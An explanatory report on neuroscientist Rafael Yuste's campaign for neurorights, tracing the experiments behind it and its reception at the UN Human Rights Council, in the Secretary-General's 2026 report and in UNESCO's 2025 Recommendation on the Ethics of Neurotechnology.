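# Rafael Yuste's international campaign for neurorights: the UN, UNESCO and national law

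## What did Rafael Yuste ask international bodies to do, and why?

Neurorights are proposed human rights meant to protect the brain and mind from misuse of neurotechnology, the devices and methods that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. Their best-known advocate is Rafael Yuste, a Spanish neuroscientist who directs the Neurotechnology Center at Columbia University. He also chairs the Neurorights Foundation, which he founded with the human rights lawyer Jared Genser and the investor Jamie Daves. Since 2017 Yuste has pressed the United Nations and national governments to adopt these rights. He initially wanted a new international convention, but by 2022 he and Genser focused mainly on new interpretations of treaties that states had already ratified.

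### The experiments behind the appeal

Yuste helped build the technology before he turned to its ethics. According to the Neurorights Foundation's *Meet our people* page, he led a small group of scientists who inspired the US BRAIN Initiative, the public research programme President Barack Obama announced in 2013. In an interview for La Prensa's *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología* (August 2026), he traced his turn to ethics to an experiment about ten years earlier, in which his team used holographic lasers to give a mouse a visual hallucination and so steer its behaviour. That night, in what he calls his "Oppenheimer moment", it struck him that someone else could use the same techniques to turn human beings into puppets.

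*Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues, 2019), with Yuste as senior author, describes an experiment of this kind. The team used viruses to give neurons in the mouse's visual cortex two proteins. One glows when a neuron fires, so a microscope can record the activity (calcium imaging). The other makes a neuron fire when a laser strikes it (optogenetics). The team then trained nine thirsty mice to lick a water spout when bars drifted across a screen in one orientation (the "Go" signal) and to hold back when the bars ran at right angles to it ("No-Go"). The score, the share of Go trials with a lick minus the share of No-Go trials with a lick, rose from 31% on the first day to 97% in expert animals.

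In the trained mice, the Go signal reliably activated the same group of roughly 14 neurons, which the researchers call an ensemble. They used a statistical model to identify the neurons most likely to activate the rest. When they stimulated two of these, the mice got better at detecting faint bars. Stimulating two neurons could make a mouse lick even with no bars on the screen, but only if the whole ensemble became active. Stimulating unrelated neurons made performance worse. Other research teams chose their targets by a different method and activated 10 to 30 neurons at once, according to the review *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior*.

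This is strong evidence that activating a few neurons can substitute for seeing something, but weaker evidence that it can control a subject like a puppet. The mice had been deprived of water until they fell to 85% of their normal weight, and they had spent days learning to lick when they saw the bars. The laser replaced the sight of the bars but did not change their wish to drink. The method also requires genetic modification, skull surgery and a laser microscope. "We are still far from using these methods as treatments for patients," Carrillo-Reid said in the Columbia Data Science Institute's *In new study, DSI researchers controlled behavior in a mouse's brain*.

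In *It's Time for Neuro-Rights*, Yuste, Genser and Herrmann (2021) went further, telling foreign-policy readers that scientists can make a mouse eat again "even if the mouse did not want to eat", and that the same could be done with humans tomorrow. The licking experiment does not support the first claim, because its mice were thirsty by design.

### What the devices can read

Telos' *Neurotecnología, neuroética y neuroderecho* (2025) broadly divides neurotechnology into devices that obtain neural data and devices that alter mental processes. Neural data is information recorded from the brain or nervous system, including anything inferred from it. Devices that alter mental processes include hospital machines that send electromagnetic pulses into the brain to treat severe depression. Many devices are brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain to a computer through surgically implanted electrodes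 or a wearable such as a helmet or headband. Most countries regulate implants as medical devices but treat wearables as consumer goods.

Researchers use artificial intelligence to decode brain recordings, which mean little by themselves. They first record the brain activity of a person or animal during a known event, such as looking at a picture or trying to write a letter of the alphabet. They then train a model to match patterns of activity to those events, and apply it to new recordings. By 2021, a brain implant using this method let a paralysed man who was cooperating and trying to write produce 90 characters a minute with up to 99% accuracy.

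In a more recent mouse study, *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, researchers trained a decoder on the brain's responses to striped patterns in four orientations. They then switched off the images and used lasers to activate neurons that shared a preferred orientation. The decoder could classify the resulting activity even though the mouse had seen nothing, so a decoder of this sort can pick up an artificial percept as well as a real one. But it chooses among four answers that the researchers fixed beforehand, which is far from reading an unprompted thought.

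Researchers can now record brain activity and then stimulate selected neurons in sequence. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* describes an experiment that recorded several thousand neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, analysed their responses during the session, and stimulated selected groups straight afterwards. Covertly reading a person's brain is still only a prediction. ElHuffPost's *Los expertos en privacidad coinciden* (2026) reported that in June 2026 data protection authorities from Spain, Portugal and Latin America expected "brain spying" in a "not very distant" future.

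### From four concerns to five rights

Yuste's proposal grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation sponsored at Columbia in May 2017. The 25 participants were neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and engineers, including people from Google and from Kernel, a company that makes brain-recording helmets. They called themselves the Morningside Group. Medical Xpress (2017) noted that Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering had already argued in a *Cell* essay for building ethics into brain research.

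In November 2017 the group published its conclusions in *Nature* as *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017). The paper named four areas of concern: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. To protect privacy, the group wanted companies to assume that users refused to share neural data unless they explicitly agreed. It also wanted strict limits on the sale of neural data, even with consent, comparable to the US ban on selling human organs. The group reasoned that data from people who willingly shared it, combined with internet searches and fitness records, could support "good enough" conclusions about people who had refused.

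To protect agency and identity, they recommended adding clauses on "neurorights" to international instruments such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They conceded that the Declaration does not bind states, so they also called for a convention that would define prohibited uses of neurotechnology and machine intelligence, similar to the existing convention against enforced disappearance. A UN working group would review whether states complied and recommend sanctions. They urged strict regulation of military uses and said any moratorium should come from a UN-led commission.

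Barrio (2024), in *Los neuroderechos como derechos 6G*, credits Yuste with the name "neurorights" but points to earlier work by Richard Glen Boire and Wrye Sententia. In the same year as the *Nature* list, the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno independently proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity.

Yuste's own list grew to five neurorights once he separated agency from identity. The definitions below follow the 2021 essay, and the examples come from that essay and the *Nature* article.

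- **Mental privacy** is the ability to keep one's thoughts from disclosure. Media reports showed Chinese primary schools recording pupils' concentration with headsets and sharing the results with parents without the child's consent.
- **Personal identity** is control over one's physical and mental integrity. A man who had used a brain stimulator for depression for seven years told researchers that he was no longer sure who he was.
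- **Free will**, or agency, is the freedom to choose one's own actions. A device with an "auto-complete" function might turn a half-formed intention into an act that the user struggles to own.
- **Fair access to mental augmentation** means a just distribution of any improvement in mental or sensory capacity. US defence research staff have discussed enhancing the minds of soldiers and analysts, which raises the question of who else would get the same advantage.
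- **Protection from bias** means that algorithms should not insert prejudice into the technology. A hiring program might reject an applicant because it misread her brain data.

Only the first two examples have happened, and the second is a side effect of treatment rather than an abuse. In response to that side effect, Yuste and his co-authors made a modest demand in *Nature*, that people should learn about possible effects on mood, personality and sense of self before they consent.

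The 2021 essay also proposed a seven-part agenda for the UN. In the short term, Yuste and his co-authors wanted a commission of scientists and lawyers to agree on a definition of neurorights, special advisers to investigate alleged misuse, and regular talks with countries that run large research programmes. Later steps included a new treaty or additions to existing ones, new official interpretations of existing treaties, a UN special rapporteur (an independent expert who reports on one issue) and a specialised agency.

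### The 2022 report on gaps in human rights law

A year later the foundation published the legal analysis behind these demands, *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Genser, Herrmann and Yuste, 2022). It covers seven UN treaties: the covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, and the conventions on torture, disability, racial discrimination, women and children. For each treaty, Genser, Herrmann and Yuste asked which articles already protect against misuse of neurotechnology, which could do so with further interpretation, and which could not.

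They concluded that the treaties are "ill-equipped" to protect the five neurorights. They found that agency is the best protected, followed by freedom from algorithmic bias. Identity is the least protected, because the treaties and their official interpretations leave key terms undefined. For instance, the covenant on civil and political rights protects freedom of conscience, but the UN committee that interprets it has never defined "conscience".

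The most concrete gap that Genser and colleagues identify concerns torture. Officials who forced an implant on a prisoner to extract a confession would be committing torture under the existing convention. A headset that extracted the same confession without pain or injury might not cause the "severe" suffering that the convention's definition requires. Genser and colleagues fear that police would then have a reason to prefer the headset. This argument does not depend on how soon such a headset arrives, so it is stronger than the passages that do.

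Other readings are more strained. In the covenant on civil and political rights, Genser and colleagues found existing protection only in the articles on self-determination and non-discrimination, read together. They treat self-determination as a guarantee of an individual's free will, but the covenant grants it to "all peoples", and lawyers ordinarily understand it as a collective right. The high mark for agency depends partly on this reading.

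The steps they asked for were more cautious than those of 2017:

- The Secretary-General should lead a common approach across the UN, perhaps through a high-level panel.
- The expert committees that oversee the treaties should apply them to neurotechnology in "general comments", their official interpretations.
- The UN might adopt soft law, meaning texts that guide states without binding them, such as a General Assembly declaration.
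- The Human Rights Council could pass a resolution and consider appointing a special rapporteur.
- UN experts on business should draw up a code of conduct for neurotechnology companies.

The campaign now proposed a binding treaty only as a last step, if these measures left serious gaps. This change made the proposal politically easier to accept, but it also made the campaign depend on general comments. Genser and colleagues describe these comments as binding on states, although most international lawyers regard them as authoritative guidance. Jurists such as Elizalde Carranza (2025), in *Reflexiones sobre el potencial de protección internacional de los derechos humanos*, still disagree about whether new rights are needed at all, and the Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee later took up the same question.

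Accounts differ on who asked for the report. Columbia News' *New Report Promotes Innovation and Protects Human Rights in Neurotechnology* (2022) announced that the UN Secretary-General had commissioned it. Genser and colleagues write that the foundation spoke with senior UN officials and then "proposed to analyze" the gaps. That describes an offer by the foundation rather than a commission, though the Secretary-General's office may have encouraged it.

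Their claim of a "growing source of consensus" around the five neurorights should also be read with caution. The texts that they say reflect variations of the list include the Tshwane Principles on national security and information, which date from 2013, four years before the *Nature* article. Elsewhere they complain that several of the same texts don't address algorithmic bias, which is one of the five rights.

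In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require the protection of brain data, and by May 2022 its Senate had approved a bill to regulate all neurotechnology as medical devices. Yuste has used the amendment as a precedent abroad ever since.

### Present harms, and a doubt about neural data

Much of this case concerns future harm. As an example of present harm, Genser and colleagues cite a factory in Hangzhou whose workers allegedly wore helmets that tracked their emotions, but acknowledge that the technology's accuracy is contested. They also mention a programme in China that used headbands to monitor attention in a classroom, which reportedly ended after parents objected.

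The consumer market offers more direct evidence. The Neurorights Foundation argues on its *Policy* page that treating neurotechnology as an ordinary consumer product leaves the collection and sale of brain data ungoverned. By 2022 it was reviewing the user agreements of such products. Its executive director, Stephen Damianos, then led *Safeguarding Brain Data* (2024), which the foundation presents as the first analysis of data practices and user rights in the consumer market. A study of privacy terms can establish what companies allow themselves to do with neural data, but not whether they have misused it.

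Yuste maintains his position in his book *Neuroderechos* (Paidós, 2025), where he again invokes Oppenheimer to argue that scientific advances need legal limits, and presents the five neurorights as protection for both brain activity and neural data. In its summary of the book in *Novedades semana 4*, the bookseller Casa del Libro highlights the dangers of mental manipulation without consent and commercial exploitation of data.

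In *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos* (2026), the legal philosopher Pablo de Lora doubts that neural data deserve this special concern and asks whether they can be traced to an individual as DNA can. His question weakens any argument for protecting neural data that rests on identification, but Yuste's argument rests mostly on what a recording might reveal about attention, mood or intention. A headset company usually knows its customer's name already and doesn't need to work it out from the signal. The *Nature* article's warning about people who refuse to share does not depend on tracing a recording to its source either. But if a company removes the names from recordings and sells them, whether ordinary anonymisation is enough depends largely on whether the recordings can still be traced to individuals.

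## What did the UN Human Rights Council do with the neurorights proposal?

The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, has not recognised any of Yuste's five neurorights. In 2022 it ordered a study of neurotechnology and human rights, and in 2025 it asked for guidelines, due in early 2027, on applying existing rights to the technology. Its resolutions on the subject do not bind states, and neither will the guidelines. Yuste and his foundation took part in this process, but UN documents confirm only some of the influence that the foundation claims.

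### How neurotechnology reached the Council

According to the Neurorights Foundation's timeline, *Neurorights in the United Nations*, Yuste met Secretary-General António Guterres on 12 March 2020 to discuss neurorights, and took part in a hearing with Guterres's office a year later. In September 2021 Guterres published "Our Common Agenda", a plan for the UN's future that mentions neurotechnology. On its *United Nations* page, the foundation presents this as a result of the 2020 meeting and says Guterres made the subject a "key human rights priority".

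Guterres made a more modest call to consider how human rights standards might be updated or clarified to address "frontier issues" and technological harms, and gave neurotechnology as one example. The foundation is the only source for both meetings, and the order of events does not show that the first meeting led to the passage.

The Council's Advisory Committee, the independent experts who prepare its studies, then took up the subject on its own initiative. It first proposed a study in February 2022, three months before Genser and colleagues published the Neurorights Foundation's report on gaps in human rights law. The revised proposal, in the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its twenty-eighth session* (2022), was subtitled "towards the recognition of neurorights". When the Committee discussed it that August, it heard from Stephanie Herrmann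 of the foundation, the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the neuroscientist Ricardo Chavarriaga. The proposal also cites the gaps report, so the foundation's involvement is on the UN's own record. But the Committee already had doubts about one right on Yuste's list, fair access to "mental augmentation", which it considered much more open to dispute than protection against interference with the mind.

The Council agreed to the study on 6 October 2022 in resolution 51/3, *Neurotechnology and human rights*, which does not use the word "neurorights". It asked the Committee to examine opportunities, challenges and "gaps", and to consult governments, companies, scientists and civil society. The foundation says that it supported the drafting and that the Council adopted the text "unanimously" after the foundation's "high-level advocacy". The official record does not mention the foundation and lists the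 resolution as adopted "without a vote", which means that no state called for one.

There is better evidence that Yuste himself spoke to the Committee. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Programme of Work* (2023) lists him among six speakers for a public meeting in Geneva on 8 August 2023, and the foundation's list of dates also records his speech. The Committee had invited both sides of the dispute, as the other speakers included Ienca, his co-author Roberto Andorno, and the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz, who thinks new rights are unnecessary.

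According to the Neurorights Foundation, which is again the only source, Yuste and Genser also addressed two of the expert committees that oversee UN treaties. It says they spoke to the committee on racial discrimination in August 2023 about algorithmic bias and unequal access, and to the committee on torture that November about cruel or degrading uses of neurotechnology.

### The Advisory Committee's study

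The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee published its findings in August 2024 as *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (A/HRC/57/61). The Committee accepted that "mind-reading" and "mind-steering" are not yet possible, but was concerned that neurotechnology can already support inferences about a person's emotions, memories or intentions, and that some devices can alter mental processes. Its legal reasoning centred on freedom of thought, privacy and personal integrity.

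Article 18 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes freedom of thought an absolute right, so no public interest can justify interfering with it. The Committee reasons that people have a right not to reveal their thoughts, and that a state may never punish someone for a thought it has inferred from brain activity. It is harder to decide what counts as interference. Advertising, schooling and ordinary conversation all change what people think, so an absolute ban must leave most influence alone. The Committee says the right protects only against "impermissible" influence, but leaves others to work out what that means for neurotechnology. Its evidence on manipulation is thin. It cites a *Harvard Business Review* explainer for its claim that neuromarketing, which uses brain responses to shape advertising, can already condition people's opinions.

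Article 17 of the same covenant protects privacy but allows exceptions in the interests of society. The Advisory Committee warns that neural data can reveal sexual orientation, personality traits and beliefs, and that companies may store recordings now in the hope of decoding them later. It doubts that current privacy law is adequate and wants stricter rules on consent.

The Committee connects mental privacy with both articles, and calls it a "core attribute of freedom of thought". If mental privacy belongs under article 17, a court could order a company to hand over a customer's neural data, much as it can order access to phone records, but no court could do so if it belongs under article 18. The Committee says that exploring the link is essential, but does not settle it.

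Personal integrity has a weaker basis in the treaties. The covenant does not name it, so the Committee derives it from the disability convention, the ban on torture and the right to security of the person. In its view, the right covers physical damage from implants, unauthorised intrusion into mental processes, and personality changes like those some patients with brain stimulators report. It recommends considering an explicit ban on exposing people to brain stimulation they have not asked for. It also wants states to prohibit the coercive use of neurotechnology on soldiers, for example to reduce their empathy or need for sleep.

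The Committee also doubts that buyers of consumer devices can give informed consent when nobody knows the long-term effects. Taken literally, this objection would apply to many new products, and the Committee does not propose a general ban on sales.

Its footnotes show what it took from Yuste's side:

- For the growth of investment in the industry, from $331 million to $7.3 billion in ten years, it cites a market analysis by the foundation alongside a UNESCO report.
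- For the storage and sale of users' data, it cites the foundation's study of company privacy terms.
- For the view that the world needs new rights, it cites Yuste's 2017 *Nature* article together with an article by Ienca and Andorno.

The foundation says it helped the Committee develop the study. The citations fit that account, but they show that the foundation had more influence on the description of the market than on the legal conclusions.

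### New rights, or a broader reading of old ones?

In the Advisory Committee's brief account of the dispute, Yuste, and separately Ienca and Andorno, argue that existing law leaves grey areas which new, specific protections should fill. Bublitz replies that these grey areas are not true gaps. On that view, it is better to interpret the core rights broadly and add standards for putting them into practice.

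The Committee's own findings are the best argument for new rights. It concedes that states and courts have made little use of freedom of thought, and that the right's scope remains poorly understood. An employee whose boss demanded a brain-monitoring headset would have few precedents to rely on, and an explicit right to mental privacy would at least make clear what the demand violated. But interpretation can clarify a little-used right, and a new one would start with no case law. A new treaty would also bind only the states that ratified it, whereas more than 170 have already ratified the covenant.

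Bublitz's position is strongest on the worst of the feared abuses, the use of a headset to extract a confession. Genser and colleagues had argued that this might escape the definition of torture if it was painless. The Committee points instead to the right to a fair trial, which forbids the authorities to put undue pressure on an accused person to confess, and says that "brain-reading" a detainee is "clearly a form of prohibited pressure". Existing law therefore forbids the interrogation even if it causes no pain.

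This leaves part of the gap open. The Convention against Torture obliges states to criminalize and prosecute torture, but they have no equivalent duty when fair-trial rules are breached. A police officer who used the painless headset might lose the confession as evidence but escape prosecution for torture. That problem is narrower than the one Genser and colleagues described, and a new interpretation of the convention might solve it without a new right.

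Reinterpreting existing rights works less well for claims that go beyond protection. Supporters of "cognitive liberty" also want people to be free to alter their own minds by any means they choose, and the Committee notes that human rights law grants no such right today. Yuste's proposed right to fair access to mental augmentation faces a similar obstacle. A broad reading of the right to health can support access to treatment, but it is much harder to extend that right to improving a healthy person's memory.

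The Committee found the existing framework "adequate and flexible", which put it closer to Bublitz on method, but it credited the neurorights proposal with showing why states urgently need authoritative texts on what the rights mean. It recommended a soft-law document and warned that new standards must not dilute existing protections. A new right to mental privacy with the usual exceptions, for example, could offer less protection than freedom of thought, which allows no exceptions.

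Yuste's position was also closer to this outcome than the study suggests, because the Committee bases its account of his views on the 2017 *Nature* article rather than on his more cautious requests of 2022.

### Four strands in place of five rights

The Advisory Committee named cognitive freedom, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity as the concepts on which states could build, instead of using Yuste's list. These four match the rights proposed in 2017 by Ienca and Andorno, who called the first "cognitive liberty". The Committee had listed the same four in its 2022 proposal and credited Ienca and Andorno there.

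Cognitive freedom is control over one's own mental processes, including the choice to use or refuse neurotechnology. Mental privacy is also on Yuste's list. Mental integrity protects people from interference with their mental processes without their consent. Psychological continuity protects a person's sense of remaining the same person over time.

| Yuste's neuroright | Closest strand | How the Committee treats the issue |
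|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Mental privacy | Links it to both privacy and freedom of thought |
| Personal identity | Psychological continuity and mental integrity | Cites patients whose sense of identity changed after brain stimulation |
| Free will | Cognitive freedom | Discusses manipulation mainly under freedom of thought |
| Fair access to mental augmentation | None | Gives people with medical needs priority |
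| Protection from bias | None | Treats bias as a risk that artificial intelligence makes worse |

The two lists overlap on protecting the individual mind but differ on equality. Yuste asked how society should share out mental enhancement. The Committee also addressed unequal access, but it put treatment first. It wanted states to provide safe assistive devices to people with disabilities without discrimination, and it regarded the augmentation of healthy people as speculative and possibly harmful.

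Yuste's list fared better with the Council's independent expert on privacy, Ana Brian Nougrères. *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies* (Brian Nougrères, 2025) quotes Yuste in its opening paragraph and describes neurorights by five aims that correspond to his. It also notes that the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, a group of data protection authorities, mentioned the proposal for the same five rights in a 2024 statement. Brian Nougrères set out principles for a model law that countries could adapt, but did not ask the Council to recognise the five rights.

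Brian Nougrères had earlier proposed an update to the General Assembly's 1990 guidelines on computerised personal data that went further than Yuste had. It would forbid processing neural data except for health or certain scientific research, which would rule out games that run on brain signals. The *Nature* group had focused instead on consent and limits on sale.

The 2025 report is also relevant to de Lora's question of whether neural data can identify a person. In it, Brian Nougrères cites the Ibero-American network's view that a brain is as unmistakable as a fingerprint. The network bases this on the anatomy of brain regions, which a hospital scan can show but a simple headset cannot. The comparison is therefore a good reason to be careful with anonymised scans, but it is weaker evidence that the recordings consumer companies hold could identify someone.

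### What the Committee requested and what the Council granted

The Advisory Committee asked the Council for a mandate to write guiding principles on neurotechnology, focusing particularly on freedom of thought, by the 60th session in autumn 2025. It also wanted resources for the UN human rights office to develop assessment tools, and further discussion of a standing expert on emerging technologies. Genser and colleagues had suggested a special rapporteur in 2022. The Committee found opinion divided on the idea because the UN already had many such posts and little money, and a new expert might contradict the existing ones.

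It also recommended that states consider a moratorium or ban on technologies that risk serious abuse, including in the armed forces, policing and criminal justice. It said companies should assess the effects of their products on human rights at every stage, and treaty committees should write new general comments, starting with freedom of thought and the integrity of persons with disabilities. The request for general comments was very close to the foundation's own, but the committees that Yuste and Genser say they briefed are not the ones responsible for those two subjects.

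States showed little interest in new rights when they discussed the study in September 2024, judging by the statement of one important bloc, the European Union. In *Interactive Dialogue with the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2024), the EU welcomed the study, warned of surveillance and discrimination, and asked only how to apply the principle of precaution.

On 2 April 2025 the Council adopted resolution 58/6, *Neurotechnology and human rights*, again without a vote. It asked the Committee to recommend guidelines for "applying the existing human rights framework" to neurotechnology, from conception and design to use. The guidelines are due at the Council's 64th session in early 2027, more than a year later than the Committee had proposed. The resolution also invites the treaty committees and the Council's other experts to give neurotechnology "due consideration". It provides no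 money for assessment tools and does not mention a standing expert or a moratorium.

The word "existing" narrows the task only slightly. The Committee had itself asked to write about applying the human rights framework, so the Council did not overrule a request for new rights. The resolution is also stronger in places than its predecessor. In 2022 the Council referred to devices that affect a person's "neural system", and it now added "the mind". It also stated that every neurotechnological intervention on humans should require explicit consent that the person can withdraw at any time.

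Thirty-one states sponsored the UN Human Rights Council's draft, including Chile, Spain, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Israel and Australia did not. The Committee lists all six as having large brain research programmes, so several countries likely to develop the technology are not among the sponsors. This isn't evidence that they opposed the draft, because a state can accept a text without sponsoring it.

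### The guidelines and the Secretary-General's 2026 report

Scholars who favour applying existing law now appear closer to the drafting than Yuste does. In *Guiding Principles for States on Human Rights*, Ligthart and Istace (2025) advise governments on regulating neurotechnology, and they have written a companion text for businesses. The Geneva Academy's *Anticipating Human Rights Risks in Neurotechnology* presents both texts as building on the 2024 study and turning "established, yet underdeveloped" norms into practical guidance. Timo Istace also wrote a 2024 paper on neurotechnology with Milena Costas Trascasas, who drafted the Committee's study.

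In February 2026 the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee scheduled a public discussion of its guidelines and two closed drafting meetings. Its *Draft programme of work* (2026) names one provisional speaker, Sjors Ligthart, and does not list Yuste, though he may have made a written submission or been invited later. The following month, Heilprin (2026) reported in *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind* that early debates in the Council centred on how established principles might apply, with little push for new legal regimes. The Council did not list the guidelines among the documents for its dialogue with the Committee that September.

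In December 2024, the General Assembly asked Guterres for a report on human rights in the administration of justice. His report, dated 27 August 2026, addresses coercion more directly than either Council resolution. According to the trade publication Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), Guterres recommends that states prohibit compulsory brain-based lie detection, devices that claim to decode thoughts or memories, and forced alteration of brain activity. He also recommends that states give neural data the highest level of legal protection.

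A UN human rights official, Claudia Fuentes Julio, presented the report to the General Assembly in October. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), the report warns that governments could obtain recordings from gaming or wellness headsets and use them as evidence in court. Guterres's proposed ban would cover the painless interrogation that worried Genser and colleagues, because it depends on whether the authorities forced someone to use the device, not on how much the person suffered. National governments would have to make the ban law, as with the Council's resolutions.

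## How far does UNESCO's 2025 Recommendation follow Yuste's proposal?

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It deals with most of Yuste's concerns, but it creates no new human rights and does not bind states. Yuste spoke publicly at UNESCO before the drafting began, but his ideas appear most clearly in a 2021 report by UNESCO's bioethics committee, which went further towards neurorights than the Recommendation did.

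### What a recommendation asks of states

UN News (2025) describes a UNESCO recommendation as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. States do not ratify it, and nobody can sue a government for ignoring it. UNESCO's constitution still requires members to submit each new recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done.

This is the kind of soft law that Yuste and Genser were asking for by 2022, not the binding convention of the 2017 proposal.

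### The 2021 bioethics report

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a panel of experts, began work on neurotechnology in 2020. It asked whether the technology requires new rights or only more explicit protection of existing ones. In the report that UNESCO (2021) published that December, the committee held that neurorights "embrace certain human rights that are already recognized", including freedom of thought and physical and mental integrity, but it also asked UNESCO to propose new human rights. It hoped for an eventual international instrument on neurorights and encouraged states to guarantee them in the meantime.

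The committee's best argument for new rights came from genetics. In 1997 UNESCO's declaration on the human genome recognised a right that the committee describes as entirely new, the right not to know one's own genetic information. Lawyers also adapted the older rights to privacy and non-discrimination so that they covered genetic data. On this precedent, states can add new rights where they need them and otherwise reinterpret existing ones.

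This report draws on Yuste's work. The committee cites the 2017 *Nature* article for the idea that people should have to opt in before a device shares their neural data. In the next paragraph, it repeats the article's warning about "good enough" conclusions almost word for word, without citing it. Its list of interests under threat includes all five of Yuste's. But the committee took its definition of neurorights from Marcello Ienca, and the new rights it discusses by name are the four that Ienca and Andorno proposed.

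The report also bears on de Lora's doubt about whether neural data can identify anyone. The committee says electrical signals recorded from the scalp can serve as a unique biometric identifier. Many consumer headsets record such signals, so this claim is more relevant to them than the Ibero-American network's comparison of brain anatomy with a fingerprint. But the committee cites no particular study for it, and telling a few volunteers apart in a laboratory is much easier than finding one person in a large anonymised database.

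The French neuroscientist Hervé Chneiweiss chaired the committee. In *Protecting our brain power from being coveted*, a magazine article about the report, he wrote that neurorights rest on fundamental rights but "need to be emphasized" because so much is at stake. According to his Collège de France biography, he later co-chaired the group that drafted the Recommendation.

### Yuste's dealings with UNESCO

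UNESCO published Jenny Dare's interview with Yuste, *Rafael Yuste* (Yuste and Dare), headlined with a warning that we must act before it is too late. He made the same appeal on 13 July 2023 at a conference UNESCO held at its Paris headquarters to prepare for an ethical framework (UNESCO, 2023). There he presented early results of his foundation's study of company privacy terms. He said in *What seemed like science fiction is already here* (2023) that without quick action, neurotechnology would get out of control, as the internet and social media had.

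Four months later UNESCO's General Conference, in which all its members vote, ordered a text "in the form of a recommendation". This ruled out a convention, which Yuste had wanted in 2017 and the bioethics committee had suggested.

On its *Other Global Engagements* page, the Neurorights Foundation says that its team contributed to "lengthy consultative processes" at UNESCO and several other bodies, but does not describe what the team submitted or what came of it. UNESCO received more than 8,000 contributions, so taking part does not by itself show influence.

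Chneiweiss and Nita Farahany, an American professor, co-chaired the expert group that wrote the first draft. Yuste was probably not a member. The foundation's page gives examples of the expert groups on which its team serves, including one at Amnesty International, but does not mention UNESCO's. The foundation would probably have included it if Yuste had been a member.

A resemblance between the Recommendation and Yuste's list is not good evidence that he shaped the text. Telos points out that Farahany's own proposal, which includes self-determination, meaning freedom from outside manipulation, overlaps with Yuste's five neurorights. A passage on manipulation could have come from Yuste, Farahany or the 2021 report.

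### From first draft to adoption

UNESCO published the expert group's text as *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024), and governments then sent comments. Bulgaria (2024) praised the initiative and wrote that a global recommendation could play a "pivotal role" in encouraging states to act. Government representatives unanimously agreed on a final draft in May 2025 after a week of revisions, according to The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025).

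The General Conference took up the text that November in Samarkand, Uzbekistan. Accounts of the adoption give three different dates:

- **5 November:** UNESCO (2025) announced that day that delegates had adopted the text, but also called the vote the final step towards adoption.
- **11 November:** This is the adoption date in the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, a summary edited with the Canadian and German commissions.
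- **12 November:** The Recommendation entered into force, and some commentators, including the law blog Inside Privacy, in *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, treat this as the day of adoption.

The likeliest explanation is that delegates approved the text in committee on 5 November and the full conference formally adopted it on the 11th.

### What the states changed

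Governments appear to have loosened some of the first draft's limits on collecting neural data, including collection by the state, and tightened the rules for schools and employers, judging by the UK National Commission's summary of the final text.

The first draft required anyone who collected or shared neural data to obtain the person's free and informed consent. The adopted version requires explicit opt-in "or a legal basis", with an exception for life-threatening emergencies. A parliament could therefore authorise collection without consent. The change may have been meant to match European data protection law, which also allows legal grounds other than consent, but it departs from Yuste's demand that companies presume refusal.

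The draft also opposed any use of neurotechnology for "surveillance of mental states", whereas the final text opposes only surveillance that is "arbitrary and/or unlawful". A government could pass a law permitting such monitoring and then argue that it had respected the Recommendation. Another clause in the draft rejected interrogation without consent, which would have covered the headset that extracts confessions painlessly. The summary does not list interrogation among its examples.

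The rules on children became stricter. The expert group had called for caution in schools, voluntary use, and a ban on marketing that exploits children's neural data. The final text adds that healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance. It still accepts medical uses and other well-proven ones, such as helping pupils with learning difficulties. Headbands that track a whole class's concentration to raise pupils' marks, like those reported in China, would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

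Both versions make the use of neurotechnology at work voluntary and forbid employers to collect neural data outside working hours. But an employee who fears for her job may agree to wear a headset she would rather refuse. The adopted text adds a partial remedy by requiring employers to consult workers and their representatives beforehand and to decide jointly with them. This helps because a works council or union can refuse more safely than an individual employee.

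Under the Recommendation, states should regulate consumer devices that exploit the brain's reward system to encourage compulsive use, and ensure that people can easily switch off the neural sensors in products such as earbuds. The draft was more specific about commerce. It would have forbidden companies to require neural data in exchange for a product or service, or to use the data for targeted advertising without explicit consent.

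Even the draft only partly followed Yuste's comparison of neural data with organs, whose sale is banned. The expert group wrote that neural data should not be subject to proprietary rights. This is closer to his position than the bioethics committee's view that each person "owns" the data, since owners can normally sell what they own. But the draft did not prohibit sales, and it let companies claim intellectual property in original compilations of neural data, which may hold much of the commercial value.

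UNESCO's publicity understated existing legal protections. A week before the vote, UNESCO (2025) said that neural data can currently be sold or passed on "without restriction". Four years earlier, its bioethics committee had noted that European law already protects health data and other personal data.

### A broader definition of sensitive data

The Recommendation goes further than Yuste's proposal in one important respect, because it covers both neural data and other measurements used to infer a mental state. The summary gives eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance as examples, and the first draft also listed typing patterns and the way a person walks.

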